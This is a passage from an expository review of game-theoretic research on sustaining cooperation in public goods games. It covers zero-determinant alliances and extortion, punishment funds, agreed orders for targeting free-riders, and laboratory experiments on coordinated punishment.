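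An alliance is weaker in games where outsiders can provide the common good without it. In the volunteer's dilemma, one player must volunteer, at a cost c, for everyone to receive a benefit b. An alliance's extortion factor cannot exceed b/(b − c), which is 3 when b is 1.5 and c is 1, and it can reach this limit only if the alliance includes all players but one. The remaining outsider can always volunteer and keep b − c, so the allies cannot push that player's payoff any lower. With several outsiders the limit is tighter, because one of them can volunteer on behalf of all. For eight outsiders with the same values of b and c, the largest factor is about 1.09.

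### What one outsider gains by contributing

Hilbe and colleagues point out that the outsiders' best collective reply to an extortionate alliance is to contribute in every round. Their average payoff rises with the allies' because the slope of the relation is positive. But each outsider decides alone, and since the relation constrains only their average payoff, one outsider can still do better by free-riding while the others contribute.

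How large this problem is follows from Akin's lemma, although the calculation below is not in their paper. Suppose the allies use proportional Tit-for-Tat, so that in the long run each of them contributes as often as the average outsider. One of the n − n_A outsiders then switches from never contributing to always contributing. The outsiders' average rises by 1/(n − n_A), and so does the contribution rate of each of the n_A allies. Total contributions rise by 1 + n_A/(n − n_A), which equals n/(n − n_A). The outsider receives a share r/n of each additional contribution and pays c, so their payoff changes by

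rc/(n − n_A) − c.

This is positive only if there are fewer than r outsiders. With a multiplier of 4, an outsider breaks even when there are sixteen allies in a group of twenty and gains when there are seventeen.

| Allies | Outsiders | Largest extortion factor | Change for one outsider who starts contributing | Change for each outsider if all start contributing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 1.36 | −0.79 | +3 |
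| 8 | 12 | 1.71 | −0.67 | +3 |
| 12 | 8 | 2.67 | −0.50 | +3 |
| 15 | 5 | no limit | −0.20 | +3 |
| 16 | 4 | no limit | 0 | +3 |
| 17 | 3 | no limit | +0.33 | +3 |
| 19 | 1 | no limit | +3 | +3 |

The last two columns are for fair allies, starting from a group in which no outsider contributes. Hilbe and colleagues' 2015 payoff formula for groups of ZD players gives the same values.

When there are no allies, an outsider who starts to contribute loses 0.80, so a lone player with proportional Tit-for-Tat makes almost no difference. With fair allies, the outsiders are in effect playing a smaller public goods game among themselves, with the same multiplier. The multiplier therefore only has to exceed the number of outsiders, not the total number of players, for an outsider to gain by contributing.

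The alliance also makes it easier for outsiders to gain by contributing together. If g of them agree to contribute, each gains rg/(n − n_A) − 1 units. In a group of twenty without allies, at least six players have to agree before they gain anything. With eight fair allies, four of the twelve outsiders are enough, and each gains 0.33 units. A collective incentive therefore matters most when outsiders can also make agreements.

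If all the outsiders form an alliance of their own, both relations hold at once and together determine everyone's payoff. Suppose twelve generous allies enforce a slope of 0.5 while the eight outsiders practise extortion with a slope of 0.75. The generous players then earn 1.8 each and the extortioners 2.4, but the extortioners would earn 3 each if they all contributed. As a bloc, they therefore have a reason to give up extortion that none of them has alone.

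Extortion weakens a single outsider's incentive to contribute. With seventeen fair allies, an outsider gains 0.33 by contributing. If the same allies enforce an extortion factor of 1.25, the outsider loses 0.13, because the allies then match only about 60 per cent of any increase in the outsiders' average contribution. The gain disappears at a factor of about 1.15. Generous allies with the same slope respond just as weakly, since the baseline changes how much they contribute overall but not how much they adjust to outsiders' contributions. An alliance that wants single outsiders to contribute should therefore stay close to proportional Tit-for-Tat.

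Much of this weakness comes from responding in proportion. Under another rule, win-stay lose-shift, a player contributes only if everyone contributed or nobody did in the previous round. Hilbe and colleagues (2015) note that no single player can gain by departing from this rule if r is at least 2n/(n + 1), or about 1.9 in a group of twenty. With a multiplier of 4, a lone player who never contributes earns 3.8 in one round and nothing in the next, for an average of 1.9 instead of 3. But if a second outsider also refuses to contribute, the first gains nothing by starting, because the group's choices are still not unanimous. As in Boyd, Gintis and Bowles's threshold groups, a player has a strong incentive only while their own choice decides what the others do.

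### Allies who act in step

Members of a strategy alliance agree on a rule but apply it independently, so in any given round some contribute and others do not. Members of a synchronized alliance also agree to make the same choice in every round, so the alliance acts as one large player.

Synchronizing does not change the largest extortion factor, but it lets fewer allies set the outsiders' average payoff. In the public goods game, a strategy alliance can fix that average only if its share of the group is at least (n − 2)(r − 1)/(n + (n − 2)r), or twelve of the twenty players. A synchronized alliance needs a share of only (r − 1)/(2r), or eight players. *Egoistic Incentives Based on Zero-Determinant Alliances for Large-Scale Systems* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) finds the same threshold for synchronized allies in a game where some players move before others. Eight synchronized allies can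 set the average only between 1.4 and 1.6 units, while fifteen can set it anywhere from 0 to 3.

An equalizing alliance fixes the outsiders' average payoff, which does not encourage them to contribute. When there are several outsiders, one can earn more only at the others' expense, and does so by contributing less than they do. Each outsider is therefore better off free-riding.

The greater advantage of acting in step is speed. When 17 allies play proportional Tit-for-Tat independently, each observes 19 other players, 16 of them fellow allies. If an outsider begins to contribute, the allies therefore respond mostly to one another and take many rounds to reach their new contribution rate. The outsider loses 0.8 in the first round and needs 21 rounds to make up the early losses. A synchronized fair alliance responds only to the outsiders, so it adjusts fully in the next round, and on average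 the outsider is ahead by the fourth round. These figures are again calculated from the definitions of the two alliances. Speed matters in groups that may dissolve or whose members care less about later rounds. *Zero-Determinant strategies in repeated multiplayer social dilemmas with discounted payoffs* (2019) extends the theory of ZD strategies to such groups.

Wang, Ma and colleagues avoid the problem of the single outsider by having the alliance play a separate game with each outsider. The alliance gives outsiders who contribute the highest payoff it can enforce, and those who free-ride the lowest. In their simulations of a densely connected network of 80 players, nearly all ordinary players contributed once there were more than five zero-determinant (ZD) players.

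That result is weak evidence about social dilemmas, because the multiplier in the main simulations is 2n + 3. Contributors get back more than two units for every unit they contribute, so contributing is worthwhile without any alliance. The simulated players hesitate to contribute only because their decision rule ignores the return on their own contribution. Dealing with each outsider separately is still a useful idea, but it requires allies to reward or punish one player without affecting the rest, which they can't do in an ordinary public goods game.

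### When cooperation is stable

Suppose everyone except one player belongs to a generous alliance. The last outsider's payoff is then a weighted average of the allies' payoff and the payoff from full cooperation, provided that s_A is between 0 and 1. The group as a whole cannot do better than full cooperation, so the outsider cannot either, and has no reason to do anything but contribute. In terms of each ally's own slope, the condition is

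s ≥ (n − 2)/(n − 1).

This requires a slope of at least 0.75 in a group of five and about 0.95 in a group of twenty. Players with a lower slope forgive too much. If nineteen generous players in the example have a slope of 0.8, they go on contributing about 98 per cent of the time alongside a player who never does, and the free-rider earns 3.72 instead of 3. As groups grow, generous players therefore have to behave more like proportional Tit-for-Tat players to keep cooperation stable.

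Some generosity is still useful because players make mistakes, and generous players return to full cooperation afterward. After one accidental lapse, players using proportional Tit-for-Tat become slightly less likely to contribute, and nothing in their rule brings the group back to full cooperation.

The stability condition applies to the last player left outside the alliance. Hilbe and colleagues assume that the allies' agreement is binding and leave open how an alliance forms. The binding agreement matters because the allies may regret their threat. If sixteen fair allies face four outsiders who never contribute, everyone earns nothing. If the allies contributed anyway, each would earn 2.2 units per round and each outsider 3.2. Each ally therefore gives up 2.2 units per round to keep pressure on the outsiders for as long as they hold out.

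For a single ally, however, carrying out the threat is easy, because withholding a contribution leaves it 0.8 units better off that round, whereas a player who fines a free-rider must pay to do so. The second-order free-rider problem therefore becomes one of getting members to contribute again after punishing, rather than getting them to punish.

Withholding contributions also hurts contributing outsiders and the allies themselves, who lose as much from the pool as free-riders do. In every round, an outsider who contributes still ends up exactly 1 unit behind one who does not. A fine can reverse that difference, but an alliance that only withholds contributions has to rely on outsiders seeing that their choices affect what the allies do later.

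### Outsiders who adapt

Hilbe and colleagues tested alliances in groups of seven, with a multiplier of 3. The outsiders played randomly chosen strategies, in which the probability of contributing depended on the previous round. On average, over 500 groups for each case, extortionate alliances gained the largest advantage over outsiders, and fair alliances produced the least inequality. But once an alliance was large enough, its members earned the most by being generous.

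Outsiders with random strategies do not learn, so withholding contributions cannot teach them to contribute. When n_A members of an alliance contribute together, each gets back n_A·r/n units per unit contributed. With a multiplier of r = 3 and a group of n = 7, they profit if there are at least three of them. Fair and extortionate allies lose part of this gain by retaliating, and they also lower one another's payoffs when they do. The simulation therefore shows what alliances earn against a fixed set of opponents, but does not test whether they can change anyone's behaviour.

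In their 2015 simulations, Hilbe and colleagues fixed one player's strategy and let the others experiment with theirs. The others could choose unconditional contribution, unconditional defection, proportional Tit-for-Tat, an extortionate strategy or a generous one, and they tended to keep whatever earned them more. In small groups, they often moved towards cooperative strategies when the fixed player used proportional Tit-for-Tat, the extortionate strategy or the generous one, and towards selfish strategies when the fixed player always or never contributed. Of the five fixed strategies, proportional Tit-for-Tat earned its player the most.

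In groups of eight, the fixed player's strategy made little difference to what the others did, except that unconditional contributors still attracted free-riders. This fits the calculation for single outsiders. The multiplier was 2, so a group of eight would have needed six fair allies for an outsider just to break even by contributing. Small groups did somewhat better than that calculation suggests, because the adapting players could become reciprocators instead of only choosing between always and never contributing.

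The same paper also simulates a population of 100 in which everyone can copy more successful players. In groups of four, generous players could not take over a population of defectors by themselves, but they could after extortioners or players using proportional Tit-for-Tat had spread. When either of these types is rare, it earns nothing in a group of defectors, just as the defectors do, so it can become more common by chance. By contrast, signaling leaves Boyd, Gintis and Bowles's rare punishers with less than the defectors earn. Once generous players had spread, unconditional contributors could become common among them, also by chance, and defectors then returned to exploit the unconditional contributors.

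Generous strategies were the most common only in groups of fewer than six, and defectors and extortioners did best in larger ones. The simulated generous players had a slope of 0.8, and a lone defector gains against such players in groups of more than six. Separate simulations that allowed all strategies based on the previous round also ended with lower payoffs in larger groups. Win-stay lose-shift held up better than generosity, but it too became less common as groups grew. Hilbe and colleagues conclude that repetition alone cannot sustain cooperation in large groups, and they name alliances as a possible remedy, along with central institutions and incentives between pairs of players.

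Their results do not show that alliances would evolve. A few fair allies in a group of defectors match the defectors and earn nothing, so they have no advantage while they are rare. A single outsider would gain by contributing only if allies made up most of the group, which seldom happens by chance in a large group.

Most experiments with people have used two players, where collective and individual incentives are the same, but they still show whether people respond to a ZD strategy. In an earlier experiment that Hilbe and colleagues cite, people cooperated twice as often with generous opponents as with extortionate ones, even though full cooperation would have earned them the most in both cases. People may refuse to reward an extortioner even when refusing lowers their own payoff.

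*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports a different result for longer games in which people knew that their opponent was a computer. After they had time to learn, they cooperated about as often with extortionate programs as with generous ones, and more than half of the extortionate programs earned more than they would have from mutual cooperation. People may resent unfair treatment less when the opponent is a machine, or they may need many rounds to learn which choices earn them more. But these experiments involve a single opponent, whose responses a player can learn to recognise. In a group with several outsiders, the allies respond to everyone at once, so the effect of each outsider's own contributions is smaller and harder to detect.

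## Common punishment funds and agreed targets

A player who has signalled a willingness to punish can still back out. A common punishment fund reduces this risk by collecting the money before anyone can free-ride. Some small societies do this by hiring an enforcer. Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2010), in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons*, describe communities that finance their own enforcement to protect mountain meadows, irrigation systems and inshore fisheries. Punishers can also agree on the order in which they will target free-riders, which lets a small coalition deter many of them.

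### Paying before anyone defects

In the model of Sigmund and colleagues, groups of five form at random from a population of 100. Each player can contribute 1 unit, which is tripled and divided among the other four players. A free-rider therefore saves the whole unit. Everyone earns 2 units if all five contribute and nothing if nobody does.

Players tend to copy whichever of five strategies earns more:

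- Plain contributors pay into the public good and never punish, so they are second-order free-riders.
- Defectors pay nothing and take their share.
- Non-participants stay out of the game and earn σ = 1, whatever the others do.
- Fund members contribute and also pay a fee G = 0.7 into the punishment fund before the game.
- Peer punishers contribute, and after the game each gives up 0.7 per defector to take 0.7 from that defector.

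The fund takes B = 0.7 from each free-rider per fund member in the group. One member's fee supports a fine of only 0.7, which is too small to deter anyone because free-riding saves 1 unit. Two members' fees support a fine of 1.4, which is enough. The five-player example with fines of 3 also required two punishers.

### Why the fund has to fine contributors who do not pay

The next table shows what a single player earns in a group with four fund members, calculated from these parameter values. In the first column of payoffs, the fund fines only free-riders, and in the second, it fines plain contributors the same amount.

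| What the fifth player does | Fund fines free-riders only | Fund also fines plain contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Contributes and pays the fee | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Contributes but does not pay the fee | 2.0 | −0.8 |
| Free-rides | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Stays out of the game | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If the fund fines only free-riders, it deters them but loses its own members. A member who stops paying the fee saves 0.7 and is still protected by the others' payments. Plain contributors therefore replace the fund members, the fund runs out of money, and defectors then replace the plain contributors.

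Fining plain contributors reverses this. It also makes contributing without paying the fee the worst choice, because such a player pays both the contribution and the same fine as a free-rider. A player who leaves the fund therefore does better to stop contributing too, and doing both saves 1.7. The fine is 2.1 if three other members remain in the fund but only 1.4 if two remain, so a coalition of four or five is stable and a coalition of three is not.

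Peer punishers can't fine second-order free-riders in the same way, because when everyone contributes, nobody has to punish, and a peer punisher looks exactly like a plain contributor. Only a defector's arrival shows who was willing to punish. Fund members can be identified even in a group without defectors, because they pay in advance. The fund also doesn't need a separate punishment for people who fail to punish second-order free-riders, since the same fee pays for fining both defectors and second-order free-riders.

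### Staying out as an escape from defection

Even a fund that can sustain itself must first become established. This is hard if everyone has to play, because a lone fund member among four defectors gives up 1.7 and gets nothing back. Sigmund and colleagues find that a compulsory game ends with only defectors.

The option of staying out provides a route away from this outcome:

1. In a population of defectors everyone earns 0. Non-participants earn 1, so they spread.
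2. In a population of non-participants, a lone fund member has nobody to play with and also earns 1. A second one can appear by chance.
3. Two fund members who meet play a game of two and earn 1.3 each, so other players copy them.

Two plain contributors who meet earn 2 each, so they can spread among non-participants too. Defectors then exploit them and the cycle starts again. In the supplement to their paper, Sigmund and colleagues calculate the long-run result for players who always copy higher earners and seldom try anything new. When the fund fines only free-riders, the population spends two sevenths of the time in each of three states (plain contribution, defection and non-participation) and one seventh with everyone paying into the fund. When the fund also fines plain contributors, the players who pay into it eventually take over and stay.

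The third step requires σ to be less than (r − 1)c − G, so that a fully funded group still does better than people who stay out. With these numbers, the fee must be below 1 unit. The first step requires staying out to be better than playing a game in which everybody defects. A fishing crew that can stay ashore may meet this condition, but a country cannot opt out of a changing climate. Sigmund and colleagues acknowledge that their result applies only where people can opt out.

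### What a fund costs when nobody defects

If nobody defects, peer punishers spend nothing and earn 2 each, while fund members still pay the fee and earn 1.3 each. The fee uses up 70 per cent of the gain from working together rather than staying out.

When there are defectors, a peer punisher gives up 0.7 for each of them, while a fund member gives up 0.7 in total. The two give up the same amount if the group has one defector, and the fund member gives up less if it has two or more. This advantage comes partly from the model's assumption that the fund can impose its full fine on every defector, however many there are.

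Sigmund and colleagues find that peer punishers dominate a population of 92 for 94 per cent of the time. Their dominance lasts because plain contributors replace them only by chance while nobody defects. A fund that does not fine plain contributors disappears much faster, because those contributors earn 0.7 more than the fund's members from the start.

When peer punishers compete with players who pay into a punishment fund, the peer punishers win if the fund fines only free-riders. If the fund fines everyone who does not pay into it, including peer punishers, its contributors win in the long run and average income falls. Sigmund and colleagues describe this as trading efficiency for stability.

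A few fund members in a population of peer punishers, however, earn less than everyone else and don't spread. The fund can spread only after plain contributors have replaced the peer punishers, defectors have exploited those contributors, and players have begun to stay out of the game. Peer punishment breaks down if players switch strategy at random about once in every hundred updates, but Sigmund and colleagues find that an established fund that fines non-payers survives much higher rates.

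How much members sacrifice depends on the fee. If the fee were 0.1 and the fines stayed the same, members would earn 1.9 each, almost as much as peer punishers. The case for a fund is therefore strongest when a standing enforcer costs little compared with what the group gains from cooperating, and when waiting to see who punishes would leave the group exposed to free-riders.

### Funds that fine contributors

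The fund in this model never fines anyone who both contributes and pays the fee. García and Traulsen remove that restriction by letting players finance a prosocial fund that fines free-riders, an antisocial fund that fines contributors, or both. Players can also plan a different response to each possible combination of funds.

A player has four choices of which funds to support, and 2⁴ = 16 possible plans for whether to contribute when there is no fund, only a prosocial one, only an antisocial one, or both. Combining these gives 4 × 16 = 64 strategies, and the option of staying out makes 65.

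The contribution, multiplier, fee, and payoff for staying out are the same as before. Each supporter now adds 1.5 to the fine instead of 0.7, so a single supporter can deter free-riding. Unlike the stable fund of Sigmund and colleagues, neither fund punishes people for failing to pay into it.

García and Traulsen first suppose that players cannot see which funds exist and so cannot respond to them, which leaves only nine strategies. Prosocial funds occasionally appear, but plain contributors replace the funds' supporters, as in the earlier model. Defectors, with or without an antisocial fund, can then exploit the plain contributors.

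In a group with four plain contributors, a defector who supports an antisocial fund receives 3 and pays 0.7, leaving 2.3. The four contributors end with −0.25 each, while contributors in other groups earn 2. A defector who paid no fee would earn 3, so antisocial supporters are never common for long. But cooperation can also break down when they spread, and plain defectors or non-participants later replace them.

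Allowing antisocial funds reduces cooperation by about 6 percentage points at the default values. Defection rises by about 4 points and non-participation rises from 44 to 46 per cent. The paper describes the effect as a collapse of the public good, which is rather strong for a change of this size. Cooperation already broke down regularly without antisocial funds, because the prosocial fund did nothing about second-order free-riders.

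### Funds that players can see

The result changes when players know which funds exist before they decide whether to contribute. A new kind of player, the opportunist, then becomes successful. Opportunists support no fund and contribute only if there is a prosocial one, much like Boyd, Gintis and Bowles's contingent cooperators. They are second-order free-riders, but they stop contributing when the prosocial fund loses its last supporter, so defectors have nobody to exploit.

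Suppose that one supporter is enough to establish a fund and that a fraction x of the population are opportunists. A supporter always has a fund and earns rc − c − G, or 1.3. An opportunist earns 2 if at least one of the four co-players is a supporter and nothing otherwise, for an average of 2(1 − x⁴). The two payoffs are equal when

x = [G/(rc − c)]^(1/(n − 1)),

which is about 0.77 with these values. The remaining 23 per cent are supporters, and 73 per cent of groups contain at least one.

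A supporter makes a difference only when all four co-players are opportunists. The chance of this is 35 per cent, and having a fund is then worth 2 units, so the expected gain is 0.7 units, which equals the fee. If supporters become rarer, each is more likely to be the only one in its group and earns more than an opportunist, so their numbers recover. The same kind of advantage kept Boyd and colleagues' punishers in the population.

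García and Traulsen explore fees from 0 to 1.5 and groups of two to ten. The following figures come from their formula.

| Fee | Group size | Supporters in the population | Groups with a prosocial fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5 | 41% | 93% |
| 0.7 | 2 | 65% | 88% |
| 0.7 | 5 | 23% | 73% |
| 0.7 | 10 | 11% | 69% |
| 1.5 | 5 | 7% | 30% |

Raising the fee reduces cooperation much more than enlarging the group does. With a fee of 0.7, the share of groups with a fund would never fall below 65 per cent, however large the groups, and each group would have about one supporter on average. This is hard to believe for a group of a thousand, where one person would have to finance the punishment of everyone else for the same 0.7 units. If enforcement costs more in larger groups, cooperation would decline faster with group size than the table shows.

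García and Traulsen find that when a fund needs two supporters, 43 per cent of the population support it and 72 per cent of groups have a fund. Players owe the fee only if enough others also support the fund. A lone supporter loses nothing and two who meet gain 1.3 each, so supporters can spread from very small numbers in a large population of opportunists. The conditional fee therefore avoids the obstacle that the cost of signalling created for Boyd and colleagues' rare punishers.

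Cooperation can also emerge without an option to leave the game if players can see whether there is a punishment fund. Among defectors, a player who contributes only when there is a fund acts and earns the same as everyone else, so this conditional strategy can become common by chance. The first player to support a fund then has co-players who contribute, and earns 1.3 instead of 0.

Antisocial supporters do badly in the established mixture. One of them can receive at most 3 from the others, pays a fee of 0.7 and loses at least 1.5 to the prosocial fund, leaving 0.8 at best, while supporters and opportunists both average 1.3. With all 65 strategies available, García and Traulsen's simulations spend the vast majority of the time in such mixtures.

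This partly answers McCabe and Rand's objection that defectors can coordinate too. The answer holds when antisocial supporters enter a population that already has prosocial funds, but not in a group where both sides have equal numbers and their fines cancel.

Making funds visible does not reduce the population's total enforcement costs. The average income of 1.3 is the same as when everyone pays the fee, whereas peer punishers who meet no defectors earn 2. Opportunists save the fee but lose the same amount, on average, in groups that turn out to have no fund.

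### Defectors who leave punishment to other defectors

Second-order free-riding can also weaken antisocial punishment, through the protective layer of non-punishing defectors mentioned earlier. *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment* places players on a square grid, where each belongs to five overlapping groups of five and copies neighbours who earn more.

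With a multiplier of 3, cooperators who punish free-riders die out at every combination of fine and punishment cost if their only rivals are defectors who punish cooperators (antisocial punishers). When defectors who never punish are also present, the punishing cooperators can take over the whole grid. Near a cluster of cooperators, antisocial punishers bear the cost of punishing and the other defectors do not. A layer of non-punishing defectors between the two groups therefore displaces the antisocial punishers on one side, while the cooperators displace the layer on the other.

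This rescue depends on punishment reducing the punisher's own payoff by a fairly large amount. If the reduction is small, non-punishing defectors have too little advantage to displace the antisocial punishers, who may then win or survive in a cycle with the other two strategies. With a multiplier of 3.8, cooperators can survive on the grid without punishment, and antisocial punishers have little effect.

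The spatial model only partly answers García and Traulsen's result for hidden funds. Their players can meet anyone in the population, and under that condition the spatial model produces only defectors unless the multiplier exceeds the group size. The antisocial punishers on the grid also punish individually. If they ran a fund that fined defectors for not paying into it, non-punishing defectors would lose the advantage that the protective layer depends on.

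### Fining one player at a time

The funds above impose the same fine on each free-rider whether there is one or four. Many real punishers have a fixed capacity, such as a certain number of inspectors, so more targets mean less punishment for each. An agreed order of targets can help.

In a group of five, two coalition members might together be able to remove 1.4 units per round, while each of the other three players saves 1 unit by free-riding. If the coalition divides the punishment equally among the three, each loses about 0.47 units and continues to free-ride, so the coalition has to punish again every round. To deter all three this way, it would have to be able to remove more than 3 units per round.

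If the coalition announces that it will fine only the first free-rider on a list, the first player expects to lose 1.4 by free-riding and so contributes. The second player, knowing this, expects to be the one fined for free-riding and contributes too, as does the third. A capacity of 1.4 has deterred three players without the coalition having to punish any of them, and the same threat would work on a list of thirty.

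Players who do not think ahead react only after they lose something, so the coalition fines the first player in round one, the second in round two and the third in round three, after which everyone contributes. Even here three fines are enough, whereas fining all three players equally would have continued indefinitely without changing anyone's behaviour.

Johnson (2015), in *Escaping the tragedy of the commons through targeted punishment*, studies this idea with 200 players, roughly the number of countries in the world, ordered from the most to the least willing to cooperate. Player i gives up (i − 2)/(N − 2) by cooperating, where N is the number of players, so the second player loses nothing and the last loses 1 unit. All current cooperators also punish, dividing their combined capacity equally among the players they hold at fault. The more a player gains by cooperating, the more likely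 they are to do so, but they sometimes choose the worse option.

In Johnson's single file strategy, a defector is at fault only if the player immediately ahead in the order cooperates. Suppose there are 200 players, each punisher has a capacity of 0.6, and players always choose the better option. If the punishers treat all defectors equally, Johnson's formula implies that cooperation stops at three players, because three punishers can take only about 0.009 from each of the 197 defectors, while the fourth player would give up about 0.010 by cooperating. About 80 players would have to cooperate at the start for the rest to follow. In single file, one punisher can take 0.6 from the second player and two can take 1.2 from the third, which is more than even the last player gains by defecting, so cooperation spreads down the whole line.

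Johnson also tests a version with 20 groups of ten, in which defectors become targets once at least 80 per cent of the group ahead of them cooperates. He compares the two rules while varying the punishers' capacity and how reliably players choose the better option. In about 12 per cent of the range he examines, cooperation could survive once established, but single file cannot bring it about from universal defection. The group version has this problem in little more than 3 per cent of the range, and it usually reaches full cooperation faster.

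Research on law enforcement supports the same reasoning. Kleiman and Kilmer (2009), in *The dynamics of deterrence*, argue that a higher chance of punishment can reduce the amount of punishment inflicted, by moving a population from frequent to infrequent violations. *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009), a Volokh Conspiracy blog post summarising the work, describes how an enforcer can concentrate on a subset of offenders until they comply and then use the freed capacity elsewhere. In law enforcement, an authority with its own staff does the punishing, so the argument supports the calculation behind concentrated threats but does not explain why a coalition of equals would carry them out.

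### What an agreed order requires

The punishers have to observe who contributes, and players have to know when their turn has come. Johnson assumes that players know one another's choices, which he considers realistic for governments' climate policies. The threat of punishment weakens quickly if free-riding is partly hidden. In the example with a fine of 1.4, the coalition has to detect the first player's free-riding more than 71 per cent of the time, or that player still gains on average by free-riding.

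Punishers also need some idea of what each target gains. A player who saves 2 units by free-riding will accept a fine of 1.4. If this player is first on the list, they absorb all the punishment and shield everyone else, which they cannot do from last place. The order need not be exact, since Johnson's results remain fairly robust when he randomly swaps a quarter of the players with others. It also has little effect when the total capacity to punish does not depend on how many players cooperate. Only the punishers have to agree on the order, and Johnson suggests using an objective measure, such as income per head for countries.

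Even when a group has agreed on the order in which to punish free-riders, it must still decide who will punish them. *Probabilistic sharing solves the problem of costly punishment* (Chen, Szolnoki and Perc, 2014) divides the whole cost of punishment among a randomly selected fraction of the cooperators in each group. When anyone can meet anyone, cooperation becomes stable once it is common enough, provided that the fine and the selected fraction are large enough. A few cooperators still cannot spread among defectors, and even a population that starts with equal numbers of each returns to defection. The lottery shares the cost fairly, but the model assumes that everyone selected accepts the duty and includes no way to prevent refusals.

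Targeting makes refusing to punish less tempting, since members seldom have to carry out a threat that works. But it also brings back the weakness of peer punishment. While everyone contributes, nobody can tell which members would still punish if the first player on the list stopped contributing. Paying into a fund in advance would show this, but members would have to pay even in rounds when nobody free-rides.

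Johnson leaves out retaliation, on the grounds that all his players recognise the benefits of cooperating. This omission matters considerably when free-riders can also punish, because they can concentrate their punishment too. A coalition that wanted to stop contributions could fine the first contributor on a list, and would need no more capacity to punish than the coalition it opposed.

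## What people do when they can punish together

Coalitions in the models wait for enough partners, pay their fees and carry out their threats exactly as their rules require. Economists have used laboratory and online games, usually among anonymous strangers, to test whether people do the same. Anthropologists have studied communities that punish free-riders together.

### Waiting for someone else to punish

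Molleman, Kölle and colleagues (2019), in *People prefer coordinated punishment in cooperative interactions*, put 2,004 Americans recruited online into groups of three. Each player either kept 5 units or contributed them, which gave every member 2 units, so free-riding earned a player 3 units more than contributing. The experimenters then picked one member at random as the target and told the other two what the target had done. Each could spend 1 unit to take 3 from the target. One fine just cancelled the gain from free-riding, and two turned it into a loss.

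Each of the 1,336 potential punishers decided whether to punish in three cases: without knowing what the other punisher would do, if the other punished, and if the other did not. The experimenters carried out the first decision of one randomly chosen punisher and the matching conditional decision of the other. Every answer could therefore cost the player money, and none depended on a guess about the other. Players met only once, so nobody could profit from punishing.

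Molleman and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 2,316 new participants and added questions to check that players understood the punishment stage. The table sorts the potential punishers in both experiments by their two conditional decisions.

| Decision | First experiment (1,336 players) | Repetition (1,544 players) |
|---|---|---|
| Punish only if the other does | 134 (10.0%) | 115 (7.4%) |
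| Punish whatever the other does | 73 (5.5%) | 115 (7.4%) |
| Punish only if the other does not | 75 (5.6%) | 72 (4.7%) |
| Never punish | 1,054 (78.9%) | 1,242 (80.4%) |

About four in five players never punished. Among the 282 who did in the first experiment, 47.5 per cent punished only if the other player did too, by far the most common choice. In the repeat experiment, this choice tied with punishing regardless of what the other player did, at 38 per cent each. The overall punishment rate rose when the other player punished, from 11.1 to 15.5 per cent in the first experiment and from 12.1 to 14.9 per cent in the second. Some people therefore do make their punishment conditional on someone else's, as the threshold model assumes, but they are a small minority of all players.

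Most of these conditional punishers were also unwilling to punish first. In the first experiment, 106 of the 134 had declined to punish when they did not know what the other player would do. Two such players in the same group would never punish anyone, because each would wait for the other. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles's punishers avoid this deadlock by signalling before they act, but players in the experiment could not signal.

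### What conditional punishers do to a free-rider's incentives

In the first experiment, a free-rider faced two players who each punished about one time in six. The free-rider therefore lost about 1 unit on average but gained 3, so free-riding remained profitable. Only 48 per cent of players contributed.

Molleman and colleagues use a simple model to ask how much the conditional punishers add. Let p be the share of people who always punish free-riders and q the share who punish only after someone else has. One punisher moves first and the other responds. The first punishes with probability p. The second punishes with probability p + pq, because a follower acts only if the first player did. A free-rider can therefore expect p(2 + q) fines, and contributing is the better choice if

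p > c/(k(2 + q)),

where c is what a free-rider saves and k is the fine.

If the fine is three times what a free-rider saves, as in their illustration, and there are no followers, contributing pays once 16.7 per cent of people always punish. If everyone else is a follower, 11.6 per cent is enough. In the experiment, where the fine only equalled the gain from free-riding, the shares are 50 and 38 per cent. Followers lower the share needed, but some people must still be willing to start punishing.

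Molleman and colleagues conclude that followers can substantially widen the conditions under which cooperation pays. This is true when a population has many followers, but in the first experiment about 8 per cent of players were followers and about 4 per cent punished in all three decisions. At those shares, the formula shows followers raising the expected number of fines by only 4 per cent.

### Why people prefer company

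Each punisher in this experiment paid 1 unit whether or not the other punished, and the target could not retaliate. A lower cost therefore cannot explain why some players punished only if the other did. The result supports the threshold model's assumption that people are conditionally willing to punish, but it does not test the assumption that punishing together costs each person less.

Players' answers to a questionnaire hint at their reasons. Those who punished whether or not another player joined them were the angriest, averaging 3.8 on a seven-point scale, against 3.1 for those who punished only in company. Players who punished only in company agreed slightly more than other punishers, by 0.3 to 0.4 points, that they did not want to earn less than their fellow punisher or let that player down.

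Another possible reason is the concern for legitimacy that anthropologists report. Molleman and colleagues found no evidence of it, since people who punished only alongside others were no more likely than other punishers to say they had been unsure what was appropriate. But legitimacy is unlikely to matter much in a single meeting between strangers with no discussion or shared history.

Two weeks later, 381 of the punishers played a different game, in which they could make their cooperation depend on a partner's. Those who cooperated only with cooperators were no more likely than others to punish only alongside others, and free-riders were as willing to punish as anyone else. In most of the models, punishers also contribute. If contributing and punishing are separate tendencies in real people, a coalition of punishers may include members who would free-ride.

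The sums were small. A fine cost the punisher ten cents, and participants earned about $1.50 on average, including a fixed payment. Molleman and colleagues leave open whether people in other cultures or in longer-lasting groups would behave the same way.

### When one request is not enough

Casari and Luini (2009), in *Cooperation under alternative punishment institutions*, studied a rule under which nobody could punish alone. Their 240 students at the University of Siena played in groups of five, with new partners each round. Everyone received 20 tokens per round, and the multiplier was 2. After ten rounds without punishment, they played ten rounds in which they could spend 1 token to take 3 from another player, up to 7 tokens per target.

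Casari and Luini compared three punishment rules, running four sessions of 20 students under each. Under the first, anyone could punish anyone, and all players decided at once. Under the second, players punished in turn and could see how much others had already punished each target. Under the third, which they call consensual, a fine took effect only if at least two players requested it. A player whose request was the only one paid nothing, and the target was not told of it.

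The consensual rule works like coordinated punishment with a threshold of 1, but the experimenter collects the requests and holds players to them, so a player cannot request a fine and then leave a partner to pay for it.

| | Anyone may punish | Players punish in turn | Two requests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average contribution before punishment was possible (of 20 tokens) | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
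| Average contribution with punishment | 4.5 | 4.4 | 8.5 |
| Net earnings in the first round with punishment (last round without = 100) | 57 | 53 | 85 |
| Net earnings in the last round with punishment | 80 | 78 | 113 |
| Tokens spent on punishing each full free-rider | 4.55 | 3.62 | 4.84 |
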